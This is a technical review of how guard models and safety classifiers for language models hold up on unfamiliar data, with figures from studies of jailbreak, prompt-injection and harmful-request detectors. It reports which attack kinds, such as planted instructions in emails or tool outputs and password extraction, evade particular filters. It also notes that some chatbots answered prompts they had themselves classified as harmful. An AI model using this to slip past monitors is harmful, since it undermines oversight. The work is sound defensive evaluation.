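Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Call the data it learned from the source and the new data the target. For a classifier *h*,

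ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

In words, the error rate on the target is at most the error rate on the source, plus a distance between the two kinds of data, plus the error of the best single classifier for both. The distance depends on the family of classifiers that *h* belongs to, such as all linear ones. Take any two members of the family and measure how often they disagree on source data and how often on target data. The largest difference between these two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½*d*. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one member can reach. (The full theorem adds a term for estimating *d* from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

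To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½*d*. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

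If a classifier errs on 4% of source data, half the distance is 15 points and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 22%. It could also be 4% or lower, so the bound does not predict whether accuracy will drop or by how much.

The distance can be estimated without labels. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish source texts from target texts, and if it errs on a share *e* of a balanced sample, half the distance is roughly 1 − 2*e*. With an error of 10%, half the distance is about 80 points and the ceiling in the example rises to 87%, which rules out very little. Safety datasets seem to be at least this far apart, since Fomin's classifier identified which of 18 datasets a text came from 89% of the time. The bound is therefore usually too loose to be useful in practice for guard models.

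It is more informative about changed labels. Suppose two organisations receive identical messages but label 20% of them differently. Any classifier is wrong about each disputed message under one policy or the other, so λ is at least 20%. A classifier that follows the first policy perfectly will be wrong on 20% of messages under the second, and more training data from the first organisation won't reduce that error. But λ can only be measured with labelled data from both organisations.

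### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Even a mild shift in the data can disrupt the decisions of a classifier that applies a fixed threshold to its scores. Suppose that a guard model's raw scores follow a normal distribution for each class of message, with a mean of 0 for harmless messages, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless messages and 75% of harmful ones. The AUC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

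A new customer's messages are full of technical terms, which raise the score of every message, harmful or not, by 1.04. Another customer's messages are short and chatty, which lowers every score by the same amount.

| Data | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | AUC | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test set | 0 | 3 | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Technical messages | 1.04 | 4.04 | 0.983 | 10% | 96% |
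| Chatty messages | −1.04 | 1.96 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 36% |

AUC is the same in every row, but the errors differ. With 100,000 harmless messages a day, the first customer gets 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000 and will soon complain. The second customer's problem is more dangerous, because the model misses nearly two-thirds of the harmful messages while raising almost no false alarms, so nobody may notice.

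In both cases the customer can fix this by moving the threshold by 1.04, which restores the original rates exactly. A sample of harmless messages from its own traffic is enough to find the new threshold. If the order of the scores had also broken down, no threshold would have helped. A study that reports only AUC on new data can therefore miss a failure in use. If it reports only F1 at a fixed threshold, a classifier that just needs a new threshold can look hopeless.

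### From forum posts to chatbot logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, followed a classifier that detects text about self-harm from its test set into use at IBM. The training data were posts from two Reddit forums. Every post from the forum for people with suicidal thoughts counted as self-harm, and every post from the forum for teenagers counted as harmless. They kept a tenth of the 40,000 posts for testing, and on these the classifier had an F1 of 97%, a detection rate of 96.0% and a false positive rate of 1.8%.

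They then ran it on 20,000 entries from IBM's logs of language model prompts and responses, using only entries on which five annotators agreed. F1 fell to about 33%, calculated from the published precision and detection rate. The published F1 of 16% does not fit those figures. On questions, answers and background texts from another internal platform, F1 ranged from 0% to 21%, though these sets contained very few cases of self-harm.

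Self-harm is rare enough in the logs to explain this fall in F1. The published rates imply that only 89 of the 20,000 entries were about self-harm, compared with about half of the forum posts. The classifier caught 32, missed 57 and wrongly flagged 74 harmless entries. If it had performed as well as it did on Reddit, it would have caught about 85 and wrongly flagged about 352, for an F1 of 32%, almost the same as its actual score.

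The classifier's detection rate for self-harm nevertheless fell from 96% to 36%. F1 does not show this loss because the false positive rate also fell, from 1.8% to 0.4%, which roughly offset it. Zhang and Ren describe false refusals as the main problem in use. Most of the flags were false, but the missed cases look more serious.

One explanation they tested is that the classifier had been trained on human writing but was now given machine-written text. When they had a small language model paraphrase the forum posts, the detection rate fell from 96% to 70%, with almost no change in false positives. This only partly supports the explanation, because the paraphrase in a published example leaves out several sentences of the original post. The classifier may have missed some posts because the paraphrase had left out the relevant sentence.

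The other explanation is that chatbot users write about far more topics than users of two forums do. Zhang and Ren collected log entries that the classifier had wrongly flagged, added them to the training data as a separate harmless class, and trained it again. On the logs, the new version caught 83 of the 89 cases and wrongly flagged only 18 entries. The fall in false alarms is expected, but the rise in detection is more surprising because, by their account, all the added entries were harmless. Perhaps the first version had mainly learned to tell the two forums apart, a shortcut that the new examples made less useful. Zhang and Ren do not say whether they kept the added entries out of the 20,000 used for testing, so the improvement may be overstated.

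### Detectors of hallucinations and phishing

Probes that detect hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, lose much of their F1 when moved from one benchmark to another. In a University of Potsdam thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether answers to questions were factually correct, and trained probes on the model's activations to predict when its judgement was wrong. The questions came from HaluEval (10,000 questions), TruthfulQA (817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions) and ReFact (1,001 science questions whose false answers differ from the true ones in a few details).

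Averaged over all runs, the probes had an F1 of 0.72 on the benchmark they had trained on and 0.43 on the other two. Four other ways of feeding the model's layers into a probe did no better on unfamiliar benchmarks, averaging 0.41 to 0.44. The table gives the results for one of Preiß's two main designs. Its last row shows the F1 of a detector that flags everything, calculated from the share of wrong verdicts in each test set.

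| Training benchmark | F1 on HaluEval | F1 on TruthfulQA | F1 on ReFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| ReFact | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The scores of the probe trained on ReFact match those in the last row, so it had apparently learned to flag nearly everything. Preiß had already discarded nine of the ten ReFact runs because they scored zero on the validation data. The probe's scores are therefore not evidence of skill on ReFact, where it scored 0.65, or of transfer to the other two benchmarks.

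The probes trained on HaluEval and TruthfulQA had learned something, but on unfamiliar benchmarks their F1 was below that of flagging everything. F1 does not distinguish poor ranking from a poorly chosen threshold, so either could explain the low scores. Preiß also measured the effect of reversing the model's verdict whenever the probe flagged it. With the HaluEval probe, this raised verdict accuracy by 19.6 points on HaluEval but lowered it by 11.3 points on TruthfulQA.

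More varied training data are an obvious remedy, which Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) tested on phishing in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained a narrow and a mixed version of each of three open models. The narrow version was trained only on emails from the Enron archive, while the training data for the mixed version combined Enron emails with an older collection called SpamAssassin and a set of recent phishing emails.

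| Model | F1 after narrow training, on Enron | F1 after mixed training, on all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.597 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.809 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.665 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that varied data let a suitable model generalise, and that Llama could not use such data. But the two columns come from different tests, and the mixed models had trained on all three sources in their test. The scores show that Gemma can learn three kinds of email at once, but not how either version would do on a fourth kind.

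Label errors make the scores even harder to interpret. Bobe and colleagues used the mixed Gemma model to look for mislabelled emails, and its confident predictions differed from 18% of the labels, including 22% in the recent phishing set and 17% in Enron. They point out that a person would have to check these emails. The 18% figure is also hard to reconcile with Gemma's 91% accuracy on the mixed test, since a model whose predictions differ from 18% of the labels can be at most 82% accurate against them. The test set may have had a different mix of sources.

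### Security documents from familiar sources

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a specialised classifier can keep its accuracy on outside data. Dobrovolskyi trained Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, on 78,358 examples to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical records, passwords and safe text. The model correctly classified 95.0% of the 1,000 synthetic documents in his own benchmark and 93.8% of 500 documents from public collections. The drop of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

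Although the outside documents were new to the model, most resembled the training data in format, style and subject, much as they would in a random split. They came from six collections, five of which are also listed as training sources. Only MTSamples, a collection of 100 medical transcriptions, was left out of the training data entirely.

| Outside documents | Number | Accuracy after training (%) | Accuracy of the same model before training (%) |
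|---|---|---|---|
| Five collections also used in training | 400 | 96.8 | 83.3 |
| MTSamples | 100 | 82.0 | 100.0 |

Training thus helped considerably on familiar collections but hurt performance on the unfamiliar one. Three commercial models given only instructions also classified every transcription correctly, so the documents were not inherently difficult.

A single collection of 100 documents is limited evidence, but the errors have a specific cause. All 18 misclassified transcriptions were labelled as personal information, often with an explanation that cited the American law on the privacy of health records. The model identified the content as medical but misplaced the boundary between the two categories. It made the same error on the synthetic benchmark, where it correctly classified only 68% of medical documents, so the unfamiliar source may have exposed an existing weakness rather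 than created one. The error would not affect an organisation that treats both categories as confidential, but one that sends medical records to a separate team would notice it immediately.

### Accuracy on the line

A drop on new data matters less to somebody choosing between models if all of them drop in step. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined this with more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They trained each group of models on one dataset and plotted every model's accuracy on familiar test data against its accuracy on data from another source. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

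Φ<sup>−1</sup>(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(old accuracy) + *b*

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of Φ. With invented values of 1 for *a* and −0.6 for *b*, models that scored 80%, 90% and 95% on the old data would score 60%, 75% and 85% on the new data. All three lose at least 10 points, but their order stays the same.

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a careful copy of the older test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the line accounted for 98.4%, even though the new images were taken years later and each model was scored on the region where it did worst. Models trained on more data, for longer or with different settings had different scores but still fell on the same line.

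The line gives a baseline for judging claims of robustness. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its old score. In the invented example, a model with 90% on the old data and 81% on the new has an effective robustness of about 6 points. A model with 95% and 85% has none, even though it scores higher on the new data, because the line predicts 85% for any model with that old score. Training on other data first sometimes moves a model off the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others, but on the satellite images both groups followed the same line.

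The pattern does not hold in some settings that are closer to those of guard models. One of Miller and colleagues' exceptions is a yes-or-no task, detecting tumours in tissue samples, where the new samples came from a hospital not included in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher scores on familiar data do worse on new data. Shortcuts can contribute to this reversal, and safety datasets contain many shortcuts and disputed labels.

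The rankings of detectors for deepfakes, which are faked or altered recordings of people, have changed between test sets. In the challenge that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020, the best accuracy was about 83% on the public test set and about 65% on a hidden set that included videos from the internet. The winning model had ranked fourth on the public set. Among the guard models Young tested, Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest detection rate on public prompts but the fifth-highest of nine on new ones. Miller and colleagues mostly compared models trained on the same data. The guard models differed in training data, policies and thresholds, so there was less reason to expect their scores on the two sets of prompts to fall along a line.

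Even where a line exists, its slope and position differ from one new source to the next. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the line helps in choosing a model but does not give the model's actual accuracy on a new source without labelled examples from it.

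## Specialised classifiers and prompted general models on unseen data

Nearly all the classifiers that did badly on new data in the previous sections were specialised. A prompted general model has no task-specific training data to depend on, so its performance might drop less when the data change. Several studies have compared the two kinds directly, but the models usually also differed in size, breadth of training data and whether they reasoned before answering.

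### How training for one task can narrow a model

Developers usually make a specialised classifier by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. The existing model has learned useful features from a broad range of data, and fine-tuning adjusts them to fit the new examples.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that adjusting a pretrained model's features can do harm. They compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the features, with linear probing, which leaves them unchanged and trains only the final layer, which turns features into an answer. Both methods started from the same pretrained image models. Averaged over ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85% against 83%) but less accurate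 on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%).

Their explanation uses a simplified model whose output is *v*<sup>T</sup>*Bx*, where *x* is the input, the matrix *B* computes the features and *v* is the head. Let *X* contain one training input per row and *Y* the correct outputs. Fine-tuning changes *B* in proportion to the gradient of the squared error, which is

2*v*(*XB*<sup>T</sup>*v* − *Y*)<sup>T</sup>*X*

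If the training inputs do not vary in a direction *u*, so that *Xu* = 0, then the gradient multiplied by *u* is also zero, and fine-tuning leaves the features in that direction unchanged. The head still changes to suit the features that fine-tuning has adjusted.

An invented example with two input values shows the result. The model computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and multiplies it by *v*. Pretraining has set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1, and the correct output is 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, but *x*₂ is zero in every training example. Linear probing changes only *v* and brings it to 4, which is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning starts with *v* at 0 and changes *v* and *b*₁ together. With small steps, gradient descent keeps *b*₁² − *v*² at its starting value of 1, so training stops at *v* = 1.88 and *b*₁ = 2.13, whose product is 4. The model is then correct on every training example, but *b*₂ is still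 1, so for a new input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 it gives 1.88 instead of 4. For a guard model, *x*₁ might stand for the kinds of request in its training data and *x*₂ for a kind missing from that data.

The remedy is to train the head first, then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, *v* would already be 4 and nothing would need to change. In the experiments, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Stopping the fine-tuning early did not help.

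Fine-tuning sometimes did better than linear probing on unfamiliar data, either when the pretrained features were poor or when the new data were very close to the old, as with a careful copy of the CIFAR-10 test set. Scores can also fall when the language model's features are left unchanged, as they were with Fomin's probes, which lost 8 points of AUC or more on datasets left out of training.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's response to instructions. If every training example has the same instruction, the model can learn to produce the right output without using it, and changing the instruction may then have no effect. A prompted general model keeps its original features and still follows new instructions, but it has not been fitted to the task and may apply a different definition of harmful from the operator's.

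### Fine-tuned judges on each other's tests

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested four open judge models, each fine-tuned by a different team, on the teams' test sets. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J were trained to compare two answers, while Prometheus was trained to grade one answer at a time. The comparison included the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given only instructions.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test set (%) | PandaLM's test set (%) | Auto-J's test set (%) |
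|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing between answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 |

JudgeLM scored 14 points lower on PandaLM's test set than on its own. GPT-4, which was not trained for either set, scored 8 points lower, so PandaLM's set is probably harder or its labels less consistent. JudgeLM's deficit relative to GPT-4 grew from 1.8 points to 7.6, and this difference of about 6 points is a better estimate of how much JudgeLM lost because the data was unfamiliar. Part of that loss may still be due to labelling, because GPT-4 wrote the verdicts in JudgeLM's training and test sets, whereas people labelled PandaLM's test set.

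In the table, a fine-tuned judge sometimes did better on an unfamiliar test than a prompted general model, but only when the general model was GPT-3.5. Auto-J beat GPT-3.5 by 5 points on JudgeLM's test set and by 8 points on PandaLM's, where it also beat PandaLM itself.

Prometheus's performance depended heavily on the format of the task. On its own test set, its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's. But it did very badly when asked to choose between two answers. Its accuracy on JudgeLM's set more than doubled when Huang and colleagues had it grade both answers separately and compared the grades, so much of its poor performance came from the unfamiliar answer format rather than an inability to judge.

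All four fine-tuned judges did poorly on LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that is better written or longer. On its four adversarial sets, they chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. The judges had apparently learned to favour polished writing, which usually accompanies a better answer.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned general models into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained three judges on the same data. The first was the chatbot Vicuna, trained to write out its verdict. The second was Vicuna with an output layer that only chose a label, and the third was DeBERTa, an older type of language model that cannot hold a conversation. Their accuracies on JudgeLM's set were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so the ability to write had added almost nothing to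 accuracy. Their verdicts also resembled one another's far more than GPT-4's. On Auto-J's set, however, DeBERTa scored only 31.7%, against 47.6% for the Vicuna that wrote its verdicts.

The judges' responses to new instructions support the same conclusion, with exceptions. Auto-J scored about the same when prompted to look specifically for factual errors or toxicity as it did with its ordinary prompt, but on a safety test the adapted prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. When told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept answering in the format they had learned. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own set from 82.4% to 68.6%, but GPT-4 also lost 11 points on PandaLM's set when given examples, so this weakness is not limited to fine-tuned models.

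Their proposed remedy was to use the fine-tuned judge for cases where its confidence is high and GPT-4 for the rest. This gave roughly GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost of using GPT-4 on every case.

Later work suggests that the narrowing came from how these judges were trained. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions in their training data, including the role, criteria and output style. They required a step-by-step analysis before each verdict and mixed in about one ordinary conversation for every four judging examples. GPT-4o wrote the analyses, and they kept only those that reached the right verdict whichever order the answers came in. A second stage used the questions GPT-4o had failed on to teach the model to prefer its own correct analyses to its incorrect ones.

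The resulting 32-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the standard chat version of the same model, and did about as well as that version on tests of general conversation. It had scored only 87.7% after learning to imitate GPT-4o's analyses, so most of the improvement came from the second stage of training. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to judge without losing its ability to chat, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar judging tasks, because RewardBench is a public set of paired answers, the format in which the judge had trained. The judge's largest gain over the chat version, 11 points, was in reasoning, which its training data on mathematics covered directly.

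### Five tasks inside and outside the training data

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, made a broader comparison using a benchmark called BOSS, which covers five language tasks, each with one familiar dataset and three unfamiliar ones. For each task, they fine-tuned small models on the familiar dataset and tested them on all four. They also tested several general models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the results below, GPT-3.5 Turbo received an instruction but no examples.

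| Task | Small model, familiar | GPT-3.5, familiar | Small model, unfamiliar | GPT-3.5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews and posts | 90.9 | 85.6 | 57.5 | 73.3 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 76.1 | 59.6 | 68.7 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 68.8 | 45.5 | 48.9 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 38.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 93.1 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 54.2 |

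(The scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 for the other two. Those for unfamiliar data are averages over three datasets.)

The small models won every comparison on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, GPT-3.5 had the higher average for four of the five tasks, though it won on only 8 of the 15 datasets. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models when there is plenty of suitable training data, and prompted general models for data from elsewhere.

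GPT-3.5's scores also help explain the small models' losses. On four of the tasks, it too did worse on the unfamiliar datasets, by 7 to 27 points, although nobody had fine-tuned it on the familiar ones. The unfamiliar datasets must therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. If they are harder for the small models by the same amount, this difference in difficulty accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the small models' drop on those tasks.

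The choice of datasets also put the small models at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues wanted a demanding benchmark, so they trained a model on each familiar dataset and gave priority to the unfamiliar ones on which it did worst. Their sentiment model, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 92.7% on one collection of film reviews and 89.3% on reviews of local businesses, neither of which is in BOSS. On the three unfamiliar datasets that are, it scored 47.4%, 49.9% and 75.2%. GPT-3.5 has the higher average on the three unfamiliar toxicity datasets, but one of them consists of comments altered automatically to mislead a trained classifier. Without that dataset, the small model would average 64.0% and GPT-3.5 would average 62.7%.

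Yuan and colleagues caution that a general model's training data, drawn from much of the web, may include the BOSS datasets. All of these were already public except the altered comments, which the team created for BOSS. They consider data published after a model's training ended the only kind certain to be absent from its training data.

### Prompted models against commercial filters

BELLS, a benchmark for filters that detect chatbot misuse, avoids much of this problem because its developers have published only a sample of it. They work at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and presented the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025).

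The prompts vary along two axes. One is the severity of harm, with benign, borderline and harmful prompts. The other is whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak. The dataset has 990 direct prompts, divided equally between the three levels of severity and covering 11 kinds of harm, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The score combines three rates:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection rate on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection rate on direct harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate on direct benign prompts)

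A filter that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The score excludes borderline prompts and harmless questions inside a jailbreak, because people could reasonably disagree about them.

In January and February 2025 the team tested commercial and open filters, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo. It also gave recent general models, such as Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, a one-sentence request to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The general models scored better on BELLS. Some of the filters seemed to recognise little more than the form of known jailbreaks. They flagged harmless questions in that form, missed many harmful requests without it, and detected no direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. NeMo, the filter that judged content best, works by prompting a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

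*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* takes its title from an argument in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. In the discussion below the article, readers questioned how far the result supports this argument. One objected that a filter runs on every message, so using a chatbot's own model to check its inputs would roughly double the computing bill. The team replied that a cheaper general model could monitor an expensive one for perhaps 10% more, but had not tested this.

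Another objection is that Prompt Guard was built to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions, not to judge whether a plain question is harmful. Under the BELLS formula, a perfect jailbreak detector that ignored direct requests could score at most 0.75. The team answered that a real deployment needs protection against every kind of misuse. That is a fair reason to prefer a filter with a wide scope, but it does not show that narrow filters generalise badly on the attacks they were built to detect.

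Readers also raised the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Companies may set their filters to flag few messages because blocked customers complain, and the benign prompts in BELLS may be too obviously benign to show how often a general model wrongly flags harmless messages. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A change that raises both detection rates from 70% to 90% and the false positive rate by one percentage point would catch 20 more harmful messages and flag about 1,000 more harmless ones. Because of its weights, the BELLS score would rise by almost 0.1, but many operators would reject the change.

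Some general models often answered questions they had classified as harmful, or refused ones they had classified as benign. This happened on about 30% of prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half with Mistral Large. The Llama models could not be included because they failed to answer the classification question more than half the time. No specialised classifier or general model detected over 80% of the harmful prompts in every category.

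### Where the ranking reverses

Fomin's study includes a comparison of systems that are nearly the same size. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, the general model that Fomin prompted as a judge and used as the basis for a probe. Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, is a much smaller detector with 86 million parameters. Fomin tested the probe on datasets left out of its training and set its threshold to match the prompted model's false positive rate.

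| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests flagged (%) | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks flagged (%) | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Instructions planted in emails or documents flagged (%) | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Attacks in tool outputs flagged (%) | not tested | not tested | 21.5 | 94.5 |
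| Attempts to extract a password flagged (%) | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 63.4 |
| False positive rate (%) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Llama Guard was trained to detect plainly harmful requests. It beat the prompted model on these and on planted instructions, which it was not trained to detect, but it did much worse on jailbreaks. The prompted model detected hardly any planted instructions, perhaps because these can involve ordinary-looking actions, and the model was prompted only to judge whether the input was safe. The probe did best of the three on every kind of attack, but worst on plainly harmful requests.

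The ranking also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. When the probe's threshold was set to match Prompt Guard's false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe detected 20% of jailbreaks, 21% of planted instructions and 12% of attempts to extract a password, well below Prompt Guard's detection rates on all three.

Two detectors of the same design can differ as much as a specialised model and a general one. ProtectAI's and Deepset's prompt-injection detectors started from the same version of DeBERTa. ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of planted instructions and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, while Deepset's caught nearly all the planted instructions but flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

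The prompted model's score varies just as much, because it depends on the prompt. Fomin tested four versions of the prompt on about 10,000 harmless texts and planted instructions.

| Prompt for Llama 3.1 8B | Planted instructions flagged (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Names the type of attack | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Includes three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Assigns the role of a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
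| (Probe, for comparison) | 68.2 | 3.4 |

Naming the attack in the prompt doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so a better prompt can help a model tell attacks from harmless text as well as make it flag more messages. Giving the model the role of security analyst seems mostly to have made it flag more. With that prompt it flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one dataset, so its warnings about emails can only have carried very little information. With a fifth prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model gave no usable verdicts on the attacks because its answers ended before reaching one.

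An operator who tries several prompts is therefore tuning the classifier, and needs labelled examples of the new data to choose between the prompts. Stronger models may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt. Kramár and colleagues saw no significant improvement from eight alternative instructions to Gemini.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking with a score of 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model prompted as a judge, scores 79.5. *RewardBench 2* reports the better of two ways of prompting each general model, so the prompt format probably did not lower Gemini's score.

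The release dates weaken this as evidence about unseen data. RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025 and the Skywork model in July, so Skywork's developers could have tested versions of the model on the public benchmark before release, though nothing in the ranking shows that they tuned the model to it. Among models already available when the benchmark appeared, specialised and general models scored almost the same. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model from 2024 scored 75.8 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5.

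The gap between Gemini and the Skywork model also varied widely by domain. Gemini was 12 points better at recognising correct mathematics and 18 points worse at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones. Without that last domain, the Skywork model's overall lead would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.0.

### Guard models that read a written policy

By 2026, several guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, took a written policy as input instead of relying on a fixed list of risks. Developers fine-tune such models on many policies and often train them to reason before deciding.

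*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the bank Capital One. The main version has about 4 billion parameters and decides for each policy whether the case is hard enough to need written reasoning. The researchers compared it with other guard models and two prompted general models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B. The comparison used five public safety benchmarks and a new set of policies from 20 categories kept out of AdaGuard's training.

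| Model | Average F1, public benchmarks | F1, new policies | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (fixed list of risks) | 74.8 | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard 7B (fixed list of risks) | 78.9 | 77.5 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard 8B (reads a policy) | 84.0 | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (reads a policy, low reasoning) | 91.2 | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| AdaGuard 4B (reads a policy) | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.5 |
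| gpt-oss-20b (prompted) | 87.7 | 85.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B (prompted) | 90.6 | 88.8 | 3.9 |

The guard models with a fixed list of risks scored well below the others, even on the public benchmarks. The best guard models that take a policy as input matched the best prompted model, and AdaGuard did so with a fraction of Gemma's parameters. On the new policies, Gemma scored slightly higher than every guard model.

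AdaGuard had an advantage in that part of the test because the same automated process had written both the training and test policies and assigned the labels. The test categories were new, but their style matched its training data. Kazemi Rad and colleagues name this as a limitation and plan to test on policies from real deployments. A prompted model that scores as well on another team's synthetic data has arguably passed the harder test. The public average doesn't distinguish between models very well either, because one of the five benchmarks, HarmBench, contains only harmful requests. A model can get full marks on it by flagging everything, and four of the seven models in the table scored 99 or more.

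Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares a wider selection of models. The company, which tests AI models, did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells guard models and has several in the comparison. Artificial Analysis states that its analysis was independent. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets: 5,083 real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic; 1,699 prompts from WildGuard's test set; and 450 prompts from XSTest, where many harmless questions contain alarming words. The headline score is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so each XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as a chatbot message. The comparison also reports the detection rate, the share of harmless prompts passed and the time per request.

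All three datasets date from 2023 or 2024, and developers of later guard models could have trained on them, so a high score may not reflect good generalisation. The models also received different instructions. The gpt-oss-safeguard models received a full policy with definitions, a list of prohibited content and six worked examples, while the ordinary gpt-oss models received a short request to decide whether a guardrail should block the message. Artificial Analysis calls the latter an exploratory baseline. A difference between the two could come from fine-tuning or from the longer instructions. Even so, publishing every prompt makes the comparison more useful than most, since anyone can rerun it on private data.

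### Size, breadth, fine-tuning and reasoning

A small guard model and a large prompted chatbot differ in at least four ways: parameter count, breadth of training data, whether they were fine-tuned for the task, and whether they reason before answering. Some of the studies include pairs of models that differ mainly in one of these ways.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard separate the effect of model size from that of fine-tuning, because the models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and both families come in two sizes. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives accuracies from an internal test in which the models had to apply several policies to each input. An answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right.

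| | 20 billion parameters (%) | 120 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (prompted) | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (fine-tuned) | 43.6 | 46.3 |

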